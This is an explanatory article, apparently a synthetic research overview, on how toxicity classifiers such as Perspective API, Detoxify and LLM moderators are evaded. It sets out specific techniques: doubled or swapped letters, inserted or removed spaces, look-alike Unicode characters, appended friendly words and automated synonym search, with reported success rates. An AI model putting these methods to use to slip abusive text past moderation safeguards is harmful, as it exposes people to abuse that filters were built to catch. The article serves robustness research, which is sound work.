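# Evading toxicity classifiers as a test of what they have learned about harm

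## What do toxicity classifiers learn from, and why test them by evasion?

A toxicity classifier is a model trained to score or label text for abuse, hate or other harmful content. News sites and forums use these classifiers to sort comments that arrive faster than moderators can read them, and AI developers use them to clean training data and grade their models' output. Small changes to an insult, such as a misspelling or a swapped word, can lower its score to that of harmless text, even though people still read it as an insult. This is a security weakness for anyone running a comment section. It also gives researchers reason to ask whether a classifier that agrees with people on ordinary comments has learned the concept people use to judge abuse, or only something that usually accompanies abuse.

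Much of the evidence concerns Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website or a researcher sends it a text and receives a number.

### How ratings become a score

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the online harassment campaign Gamergate. The staff concluded that abuse makes people fall silent or give up on conversations. That idea remains in the definition in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, where a toxic comment is one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

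To build a classifier for this target, developers first collect comments. The New York Times contributed 16 million moderated comments dating back to 2007, and Jigsaw also lists public collections, including about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that 5,000 crowd-workers rated. Raters then answer a fixed question about each comment. In the early version, panels of ten people placed comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", according to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version with four possible answers: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Raters applied it to 1.8 million forum comments, of which 8 per cent were labelled toxic.

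The developers then fit a model to the answers. In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, if seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, the model should predict 0.7. Training compares the model's output with this target, adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap, and repeats this across the whole collection. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) worked with a collection of 38 million rated records, heavily skewed towards English.

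A rater who picks "Toxic" does not record whether the wording, the target or the apparent intention decided the rating, so a classifier can learn to use any feature of the text that helps predict it. Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw acknowledge that machine learning systems, if unconstrained, "will often learn the simplest associations that can predict the labels". Swearing could be one such cue, because it is common in comments that raters call toxic. But people can insult each other without swearing, and can swear without insulting anybody. A cue that helps predict the label but isn't what makes the text abusive is called a shortcut feature.

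The published definition of toxicity is also stricter than the instructions given to raters. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the definition requires a toxic comment to be rude or the like and also likely to drive people away, while the instructions accept either condition alone. A rude remark that would make nobody leave therefore counts as toxic in training. Even a model that reproduced the raters' answers perfectly would not match the definition that Jigsaw gives its users.

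### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective scores comments from 0 to 1. Its documentation, which a user quoted on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, so 0.8 would mean that eight in ten readers would see it that way. An early page by Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, described the score more modestly, as a measure of similarity to comments that people had called toxic.

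The modest description holds up better. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic and half were not, as Hartmann and colleagues found in the technical documentation, and no real comment section looks like that. A short calculation shows the size of the effect. On an evenly split set, 0.8 amounts to odds of 4 to 1 that the comment is toxic. Suppose that only 8 per cent of comments are toxic, as in the Jigsaw collection of 2019. The odds before anyone looks at the comment are then 0.08 to 0.92, or about 0.087 to 1. Multiplying by 4 gives about 0.35 to 1, which is a probability of roughly 26 per cent. (This assumes that the toxic and the harmless comments are of the same sorts in both places, which is itself doubtful.)

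Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective's scores with human judgements. They took 1,000 tweets addressed to candidates in the 2017 British general election, 50 from each 0.05 interval of Perspective's scale, and had five trained annotators judge them by Perspective's own definition of toxicity. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being judged toxic by a majority. The scores ranked tweets much better than they estimated probabilities. A randomly chosen toxic tweet outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 90 per cent of the time. A higher score therefore means a greater chance of toxicity, but doubling the score does not mean that the chance doubles or that the insult is twice as strong. The "reader" in Perspective's documentation is an average of people who disagree.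 Individual annotators marked between 12 and 103 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, and Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that social groups differed in what they considered toxic.

The meaning of a toxicity score also varies between languages. Nogara (2023) compared Twitter conversations and random Wikipedia summaries in several languages and found that German texts received consistently higher toxicity scores, whatever their content.

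To act on a score, a site needs a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Perspective's developers recommended 0.8, and Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software for news organisations, gives the same figure as its default. Researchers have often picked their own. The choice can change a result considerably. In the British data, for example, one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets above 0.8 and ten above 0.7. Each site also decides how to use the threshold. Rieder and Skop describe sites that warn the commenter, sites that put the worst comments at the top of a moderator's queue, and sites that publish everything below the threshold without human review. Evasion is most useful on sites of the last kind.

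Thresholds also determine what counts as a successful evasion. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of texts whose label changes when they are altered, typically counting only texts that the classifier labelled correctly at first. With a threshold of 0.8, an alteration that lowers a comment's score from 0.95 to 0.82 fails, while one that lowers another's from 0.81 to 0.79 succeeds, although the first lowered the score far more. The raw scores before and after alteration are therefore useful alongside the rate.

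### Silent updates and the closure of Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training data; the other 18 criticised the tool itself. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. It was useful for studying evasion because anyone with access could try an altered sentence for free and get a result almost at once, from a system that was helping to moderate real comment sections. Jigsaw also published more about its models and their faults than most commercial providers do, and that openness is part of the reason for Perspective's bad reputation.

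Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, without version numbers that researchers could cite, and warned that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how this changed the scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them in a toxic way. When the dataset came out in 2020, 21,744 of these prompts scored above 0.5. In February 2023, 11,676 did. Around 10,000 prompts had fallen below the threshold, and 232 had risen above it.

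The published rankings in HELM, a Stanford benchmark, also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output from its 37 language models. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place for the share of its output that counted as toxic.

An evasion result on Perspective is therefore tied to the date of the test. If a misspelling that lowered a score in 2017 no longer does so years later, an outsider cannot tell whether the newer model handles misspellings in general, whether Jigsaw added that published example to its training data, or whether the whole scale has shifted. Comparisons within a single study are safer if the experimenters scored the original and altered text at about the same time. Someone who took the original's score from an old dataset and scored only the altered version would mistake some of the downward drift in scores for successful evasion.

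Soon nobody will be able to rerun these tests on Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. The archive preserves a baseline for existing comments, but it cannot supply scores for newly altered ones, which are most of what an evasion test needs.

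The old results are still relevant to other systems after Perspective's closure, because researchers used its scores as training labels for further classifiers, and Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the rating datasets that Jigsaw published. When one of these classifiers makes the same mistake as Perspective, that is weaker confirmation than the same mistake in a system developed independently.

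### Three kinds of classifier

Every text classifier first splits its input into tokens, the units the model reads, and converts each into numbers. In the simplest designs, each token is a word. The developers fix a vocabulary at training time and replace any word outside it with a single "unknown" token, so a misspelt insult and the name of an obscure mineral look identical to the model. Character-based models use letters as tokens, so a misspelling changes only one or two of them, but the sequences are longer and the model must learn from data which strings of letters belong together. Jigsaw eventually adopted a similar approach with Charformer, a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text (one for each plain English letter). Lees and colleagues explain that Charformer forms candidate blocks of one to four bytes at every position, scores each block, and blends the blocks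 in proportion to their scores. It thereby learns something like word pieces during training. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages. English stayed on an earlier model at that point, which matters when interpreting attacks on English text from those years.

Charformer is also a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs each token against the others in the text, so that an earlier "not" can change how the model interprets a later "stupid". Most transformers for this task, including the widely used BERT, process pieces of words instead of bytes. Developers first train such a model on large amounts of unrated text by hiding some tokens and making it predict them, then fit it to the raters' answers. Its vocabulary contains whole common words and fragments that combine to form other words; a version of BERT that Jigsaw built for comparison had 200,000 entries. An unfamiliar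 spelling therefore rarely becomes an unknown token, but it breaks into different fragments from the correct spelling, and that sequence of fragments may have seldom appeared in comments that raters called toxic. Lees and colleagues say that fixed vocabularies in general handle misspellings, emojis and disguised words poorly.

An LLM moderator is a large language model that an operator instructs to judge whether a text breaks a content rule. These models are also transformers, usually with word-piece tokens, but they are far larger, and the operator can write a definition of harm when using them. Hartmann and colleagues cite Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as openly available models that accept such a written policy. They note that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. The shift to LLM moderators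 is already under way. On the support forum of Discourse, a forum platform, users who asked what should replace Perspective were advised to use a general AI model.

### The argument from evasion

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back some of the rated comments and see how well the model predicts their ratings. This is a weak test of what the model has learned, because the held-back comments come from the same pool as the training data. If swearing predicts the label in the training data, it will also predict it in the held-back comments, so a model that relies on swearing will do well. Hartmann and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks whose labels derive from Perspective's own rating scheme. They note that agreement with these benchmarks shows that a classifier follows the scheme, but leaves open whether the scheme captures toxicity. Altered texts can test whether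 a model relies on a cue such as swearing, because they disguise or remove the cue while keeping what people respond to.

Researchers call such a text an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has changed so that a model's answer flips when, by human judgement, it should not. The idea became prominent in work on images, where a change to the pixels can be too slight for a person to notice. A reader can see every changed letter in a sentence, so the requirement for text is instead "meaning preservation", which is met when people judge that the altered text says the same thing as the original and is as abusive. Hosseini and colleagues applied the idea to Perspective within days of its public demonstration, and doubling a letter in "idiot" lowered one sentence's toxicity score from 84 per cent to 20.

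From results of this kind one can build an argument about what classifiers have learned:

1. People judge an abusive text and its altered version to be equally abusive.
2. The classifier does not: it scores the original as toxic and the altered version as harmless.
3. Whoever or whatever has the human concept of abuse shares its invariances, which means giving the same answer when a text changes in ways that make no difference to people's judgement.
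4. Therefore the classifier has learned something other than the human concept.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so any dispute has to be about the premises, and each needs different evidence. Only studies in which people rate the altered texts can establish the first premise, that the texts are still abusive. An attacker's assurance is not enough, and neither is a high attack success rate, because a change that made a message milder would also lower its score. Attack measurements test the second premise, that the alteration lowers the classifier's score. They have to cover each kind of classifier separately, since a change that turns a word into an unknown token may have little effect on a model that reads characters. Experiments in which developers add altered texts to the training data also test this premise, because they show whether new alterations still lower the scores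 of a retrained model.

The third premise is about what it takes to have a concept, and counting flipped labels cannot confirm it. The relevant evidence is about where the failure arises. If the classifier gives the right answer once the standard spelling is restored (normalisation), the fault may lie in how it reads the word. If it still fails on a correctly spelt paraphrase that people find just as insulting, misreading the altered spelling cannot explain the failure. Mistakes on unaltered comments, such as a high score for a harmless sentence that contains an insulting word, are also relevant to the conclusion, and they do not depend on the first two premises.

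## How do misspellings and altered spacing hide an insult from a classifier?

Jigsaw put a public demonstration of Perspective online on 23 February 2017. Four days later, according to the University of Washington, a team of its electrical engineers posted a paper on how to get insults past Perspective. Hosseini and colleagues had only black-box access, meaning they could submit a sentence and get its score but could not inspect the model or its training data. An attacker with this access works by trial and error, altering the insulting word and resubmitting the sentence until the score drops.

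Researchers tried this on nine sentences that Jigsaw gave as examples on its demonstration page. The originals scored between 79 and 91 per cent, and the altered versions between 2 and 20. One alteration doubled a letter in "idiot" ("idiiot"). Putting a dot inside "moron" ("mo.ron") lowered the score of "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" from 80 per cent to 13, and swapping two letters of "stupid" lowered "It's stupid and wrong" from 89 per cent to 17.

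The nine hand-altered sentences in the paper by Hosseini and colleagues show that such changes can hide an insult from Perspective. The paper doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. Some probably did fail, since the paper describes Perspective as "somewhat robust" to toxic words misspelt at random.

Two of their other observations are more informative about the cause. Perspective gave most misspelt words and random strings the same score, 34 per cent, so a misspelt insult usually scored no higher than random letters. A misspelling that lowered the score of one sentence also lowered the score of others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of misspellings that worked and reuse them.

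Both observations would make sense if Perspective turned every unfamiliar word into the same unknown token. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) describes an early version of Perspective that fits this explanation. It was a neural network that used GloVe, a published table with a row of numbers for each of several hundred thousand words and no row for a misspelling that isn't among them.

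### How a word-based model loses the insult

A small, made-up classifier shows how the unknown token affects a score. It uses logistic regression, a simple method of classifying text, and has a weight for each word in its vocabulary. It adds the weights of the words in a comment to a constant called the bias, then converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the bias is −2, "you" has a weight of 0.3, "idiot" has a weight of 4, and "are", "an" and the unknown token each have a weight of 0.

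- "You are an idiot": z = −2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 2.3, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.3)) = 0.91.
- "You are an idiiot": z = −2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = −1.7, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(1.7)) = 0.15.

A site with a threshold of 0.8 would block the first comment and publish the second. The model would also give 0.15 to "You are an ichthyologist" if "ichthyologist" were missing from its vocabulary, so the low score does not mean that it has learned that "idiiot" is a mild word.

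The same sum explains why alterations transfer from one comment to another. Misspelling "idiot" takes 4 away from z whatever else the comment contains. But any other insults keep their weights, so an attacker has to alter those too. Hosseini and colleagues altered both "stupid" and "ignorant" to bring the score of "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" down from 91 per cent to 11.

The toy model oversimplifies by giving the same score to every misspelling outside its vocabulary. On Perspective, random misspellings worked less reliably than chosen ones. One possible reason is that vocabularies built from large collections of text include common misspellings, which then have their own rows.

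An unknown token can also count as evidence that a comment is harmless. During training it stands in for rare words, and if most of the comments containing them are harmless, its weight becomes negative. In the toy model, a weight of −0.5 would lower the score of the misspelt comment from 0.15 to 0.10. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, found a real case in a hate speech classifier built on only 2,435 tweets. In the tweets that were offensive but not hateful, on average over 40 per cent of the words had become unknown tokens. The model associated these tokens with the non-hateful class, so it at first seemed unusually good at not flagging such tweets.

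Altered spacing works in the same way on word-based models, because they use spaces to decide where words begin and end. A space in the middle of "idiot" produces two strings that are probably both unknown. Removing every space from a comment turns it into one unknown token. For "Youareanidiot", z in the toy model is −2 + 0 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12, and any other comment with its spaces removed gets the same score.

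### Lost letter sequences and unfamiliar fragments

A simple character-based model counts short runs of letters and gives each run a weight, so it doesn't need to recognise whole words. "Idiot" contains ten runs of two to five letters, from "id" to the full word. Six of these remain in "idiiot", and the four that disappear include the longest and most distinctive. If the weight of 4 in the toy model were spread evenly over the ten runs, the misspelt word would keep 2.4 of it, and the comment would score 0.67 instead of 0.15.

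The protection depends on the alteration, though. In "idoit", where two letters have changed places, only "id" survives out of the ten. The word would keep a weight of 0.4 and the comment would score 0.21, not much better than with a word-based model. (Real models spread their weights unevenly, and some of the new runs may have weights of their own.)

Removing spaces does less damage here, because the runs inside each word stay intact. The model loses only the runs that include a space, which mark the beginnings and ends of words.

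Neural networks that process characters or bytes can learn more flexible patterns than a list of runs allows, and this seems to help. Lees and colleagues randomly replaced letters in English comments with substitutes that people could still read, at rates from 10 to 50 per cent. None of the models had been specially trained for such text. At every rate, their byte-level model was better than the earlier Perspective system and two others at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, though its performance also declined as the rate rose.

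Subword models such as BERT break an unfamiliar spelling into fragments. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect language models, a multilingual version of BERT keeps "doctor" as a single token but splits the typo "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". When a misspelled insult is split this way, the classifier no longer receives the token it learned to associate with toxic ratings, and the fragments that replace it may have appeared in its training data only in unrelated words.

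The fragments can also make a harmless word look like an insult. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), an extra "s" in "assembly" splits the word into "ass" and "sembly". A toxicity classifier might well score a comment about a school assembly as more toxic because of that typo.

A transformer can partly compensate for strange fragments because it also uses the surrounding tokens. The words "You are such an" make an insult more likely whatever fragments come next. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested how well language models cope with correctly spelled text that is split in unusual ways, for example into single characters. Models that had been through instruction training, which teaches them to follow requests, coped well, but models without it could not continue the text coherently. Toxicity classifiers of BERT's type are much smaller and get no instruction training, so the instruction-trained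 models' success may not extend to them.

### Look-alike characters

A reader can usually see which letters of a text someone has changed, unless the replacements are look-alike characters. Unicode, the standard computers use to represent writing, assigns a separate number to each character of each alphabet, and some characters from different alphabets look the same on screen, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Unicode also includes characters that take up no visible space.

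A word that contains a look-alike character is as unfamiliar to a word-based model as a misspelling. A character-based model loses every sequence of characters that included the replaced letter. A subword model splits the word differently, often into rare fragments or single characters. Byte-based models are also affected, because a Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes, neither of which matches the single byte of the English letter it replaces.

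Replacing letters with look-alike characters is the closest equivalent in text to the invisible pixel changes in image research. When the replacement looks identical to the original letter, people read the comment the same way because what they see has not changed. Less exact replacements, such as a digit that resembles a letter, are visible, so researchers need to test whether people still read the word the same way.

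### Six attacks on seven classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of these weaknesses. They rebuilt seven published classifiers. Two used runs of characters and had learned from Wikipedia comments that raters had labelled as personal attacks or as ordinary. The other five used words and had learned from collections of tweets. The researchers then wrote programs for six attacks and applied each of them to the hateful comments in the test data:

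- swapping two letters inside longer words
- replacing letters with similar-looking digits
- inserting a space into words
- removing all spaces
- adding between 10 and 50 common English words to the end
- adding the same number of words that are common in non-hateful training comments

The table gives the F1 scores they reported for the hateful class, for classifiers with no defence against the attacks. F1 combines the share of hateful comments that the classifier catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and it is high only when both are high. Because the attacks changed only hateful comments, a lower F1 means that the classifier missed more of them, and an F1 of 0 means that it caught none. "CNN+GRU" and "LSTM" are types of neural network that predate the transformer.

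| Classifier | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Digits | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Characters, neural network (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Words, CNN+GRU (first Twitter set) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
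| Words, CNN+GRU (second Twitter set) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Words, CNN+GRU (third Twitter set) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Words, LSTM (second Twitter set) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Words, logistic regression (first Twitter set, three classes) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Removing spaces lowered the scores of all five word-based classifiers to 0 or 0.01, as the toy model predicts. Without spaces, every comment becomes the same unknown token, so a classifier has to give them all the same label, which in these cases was "not hateful". The character-based classifiers' scores fell to about 0.55, a serious loss but far from complete failure. Inserting spaces did not affect these classifiers.

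Some of the gap between the character-based and word-based classifiers may come from the data. Both character-based classifiers were trained on Wikipedia comments, which were about four times as long as the tweets on average, and a longer comment leaves more intact text when some of its words are damaged. Training data clearly mattered among the word-based classifiers. With spaces inserted, the same type of network scored 0.43 after training on one Twitter set and 0.08 after training on another. The collapse when spaces are removed is easier to attribute to the design, because a word-based model then has no words it can recognize, whatever its training data.

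Kahu and Ahuja tried similar alterations on Perspective with many more comments than Hosseini and colleagues had. Their paper appeared in 2025, but its references and access dates stop in 2019, so the results almost certainly describe a version of Perspective from around then. They started from 20,705 tweets that other researchers had collected as hate speech. For attacks on single words, they found the most toxic word in each tweet by deleting one word at a time and noting how far the score fell. They then counted the tweets that an alteration moved out of the top third of Perspective's scale.

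Swapping letters in the two most toxic words moved 31 per cent of the tweets, and removing all spaces moved 80 per cent. Removing spaces would also work better than swapping letters against word-based models. The paper's headline figure is 86.8 per cent, for an attack that combined look-alike letters with a change to the spacing. This includes tweets for which Perspective returned an error instead of a score because it did not recognise the language, and without them the figure is 79.8 per cent. The lower figure is safer, because whether an error lets a comment through depends on the site. It is also a share of all the tweets, including those that started outside the top third. The paper contains little evidence that the altered tweets kept their meaning, beyond the unanimous opinion of the researchers' classmates about the examples they saw.

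### Why one friendly word lowers the score

Adding words to the end of a comment leaves the insult unchanged, but it was the most effective of the six attacks on the character-based classifiers, lowering their performance scores from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.50. It worked because, in these classifiers, evidence from one part of a comment can offset evidence from another.

Suppose the toy model also has a weight of −1.5 for "love", because the word is common in harmless comments. Adding "love" to "You are an idiot" lowers z from 2.3 to 0.8 and the score from 0.91 to 0.69. Adding it twice lowers the score to 0.33, even though "idiot" is still spelt correctly and keeps its full weight of 4.

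Gröndahl and colleagues combined this with removing spaces. In the toy model, "Youareanidiot love" consists of an unknown token and a friendly word, so z is −2 + 0 − 1.5 = −3.5 and the score is 0.03. On the real classifiers, adding "love" to comments without spaces brought the word-based models to 0.01 or below and the character-based models to 0.52 and 0.55. They also tested the nine sentences from 2017 on Perspective. Jigsaw had updated it by then, and the original misspellings no longer worked as well, but the combined attack lowered the scores of all nine sentences from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37. At the time, Perspective labelled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be considered toxic.

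Adding words without removing spaces had little effect on one word-based classifier, the logistic regression model. It sorted tweets into three classes (hateful, offensive and neither), and most of its training tweets were offensive. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that friendly words had little effect because they are not evidence that a tweet is offensive, so adding them to a hateful tweet did not make the model more likely to classify it as offensive.

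They argue that the problem lies in treating hate speech detection as ordinary classification, because a comment is hateful if it contains hateful material, while a classifier decides by which kind of material is more prevalent. Prevalence is a sensible guide to whether an article is about sport or politics. It works less well for abuse, because adding an insult to a friendly message makes the message abusive, but adding friendly words to an insult does not normally undo the insult.

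However, added words can sometimes change whether a comment is an insult. "You are an idiot" no longer insults the reader if followed by "is what he shouted at me", and adding "love" at the end may turn it into teasing between two people who know each other. A classifier that scored only the worst phrase would get these cases wrong. The attack with random words avoids this problem because unrelated words give a reader no reason to take the insult differently.

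The result is also relevant to whether classifiers fail only because they don't recognize altered words. When an attacker adds words but keeps the spaces, the original words are unaltered, so correcting the spelling would change nothing. Adding a word can also have the opposite effect, as when a swear word raises the toxicity score of a friendly sentence.

### Character alterations on newer classifiers

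Most of these early targets were word-based, and developers have since largely moved to subword and byte-level models, which withstand a fair amount of random damage. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on toxic comments damaged in various ways. Even at the highest setting, which targeted 80 per cent of the words, respelling words as they sound reduced its performance by at most about 10 per cent, and removing vowels by about 15 per cent. Inserting symbols between letters was among the most harmful alterations. It reduced performance by around 30 per cent at that setting, but the effect was fairly small when half the words or fewer were targeted.

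*Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) deleted 15 per cent of the characters in a sample of 3,000 tweets, which lowered RoBERTa's F1 by 21 points to 76 per cent. RoBERTa still classified most tweets correctly, even though the deletions damaged much of the text. If each character has a 15 per cent chance of deletion, about 56 per cent of five-letter words lose at least one letter (1 minus 0.85 to the fifth power).

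An attacker chooses which words to damage. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered words they had identified as relevant to toxicity, then tested several widely used classifiers on the altered comments. Half of the comments were toxic and half were harmless, and they altered both halves in the same way so that no classifier could do well just by detecting the alterations. A classifier that labelled every comment harmless would get 50 per cent right.

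Perspective classified about 87 per cent of the unaltered comments correctly, a figure inferred from the relative drop that Kang and colleagues report. Its accuracy was 77 per cent with symbols inserted into words, 70 per cent with letters swapped, and 61 per cent with letters removed. The accuracy of OpenAI's moderation service fell from around 84 per cent to 66 per cent with inserted symbols and to 51 per cent, barely better than chance, with look-alike characters. Most versions of Detoxify and similar open classifiers also did badly on look-alikes, but the multilingual version of Detoxify still got 83 per cent right, perhaps partly because its vocabulary covers several alphabets.

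These figures overstate how often an alteration succeeds, because Kang and colleagues kept only altered comments that had already fooled another detector. They also used Perspective's own scores to help choose which words to alter, which put Perspective at a particular disadvantage. The comparisons between alterations are more useful than the absolute numbers. When unrelated harmless words preceded the comment, OpenAI's service scored 81 per cent, close to its result on unaltered text, while Perspective fell to 64 per cent. Added words and altered letters therefore exploit separate weaknesses, and a classifier can have one without much of the other.

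It is also unclear which kind of model produced Perspective's results. *Digital Guardians* (2025) describes Perspective as currently using Charformer, a byte-level model, but cites Jigsaw's 2022 paper, in which an earlier model still handled English. If Perspective had switched English to Charformer by the time of the test, the results would show that processing bytes is not enough to withstand a targeted attack.

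Altered spacing also remains a problem. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report on a subword classifier for Polish that they developed at the software company Billennium. It recognised only 41 per cent of hateful test sentences with added spaces, and they attribute such failures to the effect of the alterations on subword tokens. But it recognised only 54 per cent of all the hateful sentences in the same test, and 30 per cent of those in which a slur was the only sign of hate. It may therefore have missed many of the spaced-out sentences for reasons other than the spaces. An attack success rate that counted only sentences the classifier recognised before they were altered would avoid this confusion.

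*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) found a similar weakness in a BERT-type Korean classifier that had already been trained on altered text. It misclassified 35 per cent of texts with disrupted spacing or syllables, 36 per cent of those with inserted symbols and emojis, and 27 per cent of those respelt by sound.

Chinese allows a different kind of alteration, because many characters consist of smaller components that also exist as separate characters. A writer can set the components side by side, or replace the components with similar shapes from another script. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent large language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on matched pairs of original and altered texts. People who saw the altered characters individually and without context identified 99 per cent of them. The share of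 harmful texts that the models missed rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points after the alterations.

Wang and colleagues also found that changing only the words that decided the label, such as an insult or the name of the group under attack, hurt the models' performance more than changing only the words around them. This is further evidence that attackers gain most by altering the insult. But the alterations also made the models flag harmless texts more often, by 4.7 points. Unfamiliar characters therefore led these larger models to errors in both directions, whereas in the toy model an unfamiliar word contributes nothing and the score drifts towards harmless.

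## How do word substitutions and paraphrases change the classifier's verdict?

Researchers have attacked classifiers by misspelling insults, replacing insults with similar words, and rewriting whole sentences. Replacing words and rewriting sentences often lower scores more reliably than misspelling does, but the results are harder to interpret. Readers still recognize "idiiot" as "idiot", while a synonym may be a milder insult or no insult at all.

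### How a program finds a substitute

Trying every combination of substitutes would take far too long. A comment of 20 words with 20 candidates for each word has more than 10^26 possible versions. Most programs therefore change one word at a time and start with the word that affects the score most. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, use this method in an attack they call ToxicTrap:

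1. The program deletes each word in turn, or replaces it with an unknown token, and records how far the score moves. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, it collects candidate substitutes. They can come from a thesaurus, from a BERT model that guesses which words would fit the gap, or from word embeddings such as GloVe, in which words used in similar contexts have similar numbers.
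3. It discards candidates that break its constraints. In ToxicTrap, a substitute must be the same part of speech as the original, the program may change at most 10 per cent of the words, and a separate model that compares sentences must give the two versions a similarity of at least 0.84, where 1 means identical.
4. It keeps a substitute that lowers the score. If the text still counts as toxic, it moves on to the next most important word, and it stops when the label flips or no permitted changes remain.

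Suppose a classifier scores "Some idiot wrote this article" at 0.92, against a threshold of 0.8. (All the scores in this example are invented.) Deleting "idiot" lowers the score to 0.12, while deleting any other word changes it by at most 0.02. The program therefore tries replacements for "idiot", starting with the most similar one.

| Candidate | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| moron | 0.93 | Rejected, because the score is no lower |
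| idiotic | not scored | Rejected, because it is an adjective |
| fool | 0.71 | Below the threshold of 0.8, so the program stops |
| amateur | 0.34 | Tried only if the threshold is lower |

The result is "Some fool wrote this article", which is still an insult. With a threshold of 0.5, "fool" would not be enough, and the program would go on to try "amateur". That would also count as a successful attack, but many moderators would allow a comment that calls a writer an amateur. A lower threshold can therefore lead the search to less insulting words.

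### When the milder score is correct

A rough synonym is good enough for many classification tasks, since a film review is still a film review if "movie" replaces "film". But a classifier for abuse is supposed to judge how strong a word is, among other things, so if it scores a synonym lower, people may well find that synonym less offensive too. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) make this objection to ordinary synonym attacks in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*. They expect such attacks to replace offensive language with less offensive language and so lose the meaning.

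Bespalov and colleagues print examples from ToxicTrap that counted as successes even though the new word clearly removed the swearing or the insult. In a tweet about a band's "shitty arena tour", the program replaced the swear word with "lousy" in one version and "wild" in another. "Lousy" keeps the criticism without the swearing, and "wild" could be praise. In another tweet, the BERT model replaced an insult with "child". The model fills gaps with words that fit the sentence, and a harmless noun can fit as well as an insult.

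One original comment may not have been abusive. The dataset treats "More queer lady Templars. That's my point." as toxic, although the writer seems to be asking for more such characters in a story or game. A flipped label for that comment could correct a mistake in the data.

But some of ToxicTrap's successes are real errors by the classifier. When the program replaced "idiot" in "The village idiot" with a cruder insult, the toxicity score fell from 93 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

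Bespalov and colleagues tested the ToxicTrap attack on three transformer classifiers they had trained, two on Jigsaw's comments and one on tweets. They attacked only toxic texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Using only synonyms, the attack succeeded on about 96 per cent of these texts for both Jigsaw classifiers and 67 per cent for the tweet classifier. Allowing misspellings and look-alike characters as well raised the rates to about 99 and 72 per cent. The search needed fewer than 50 queries per text on average.

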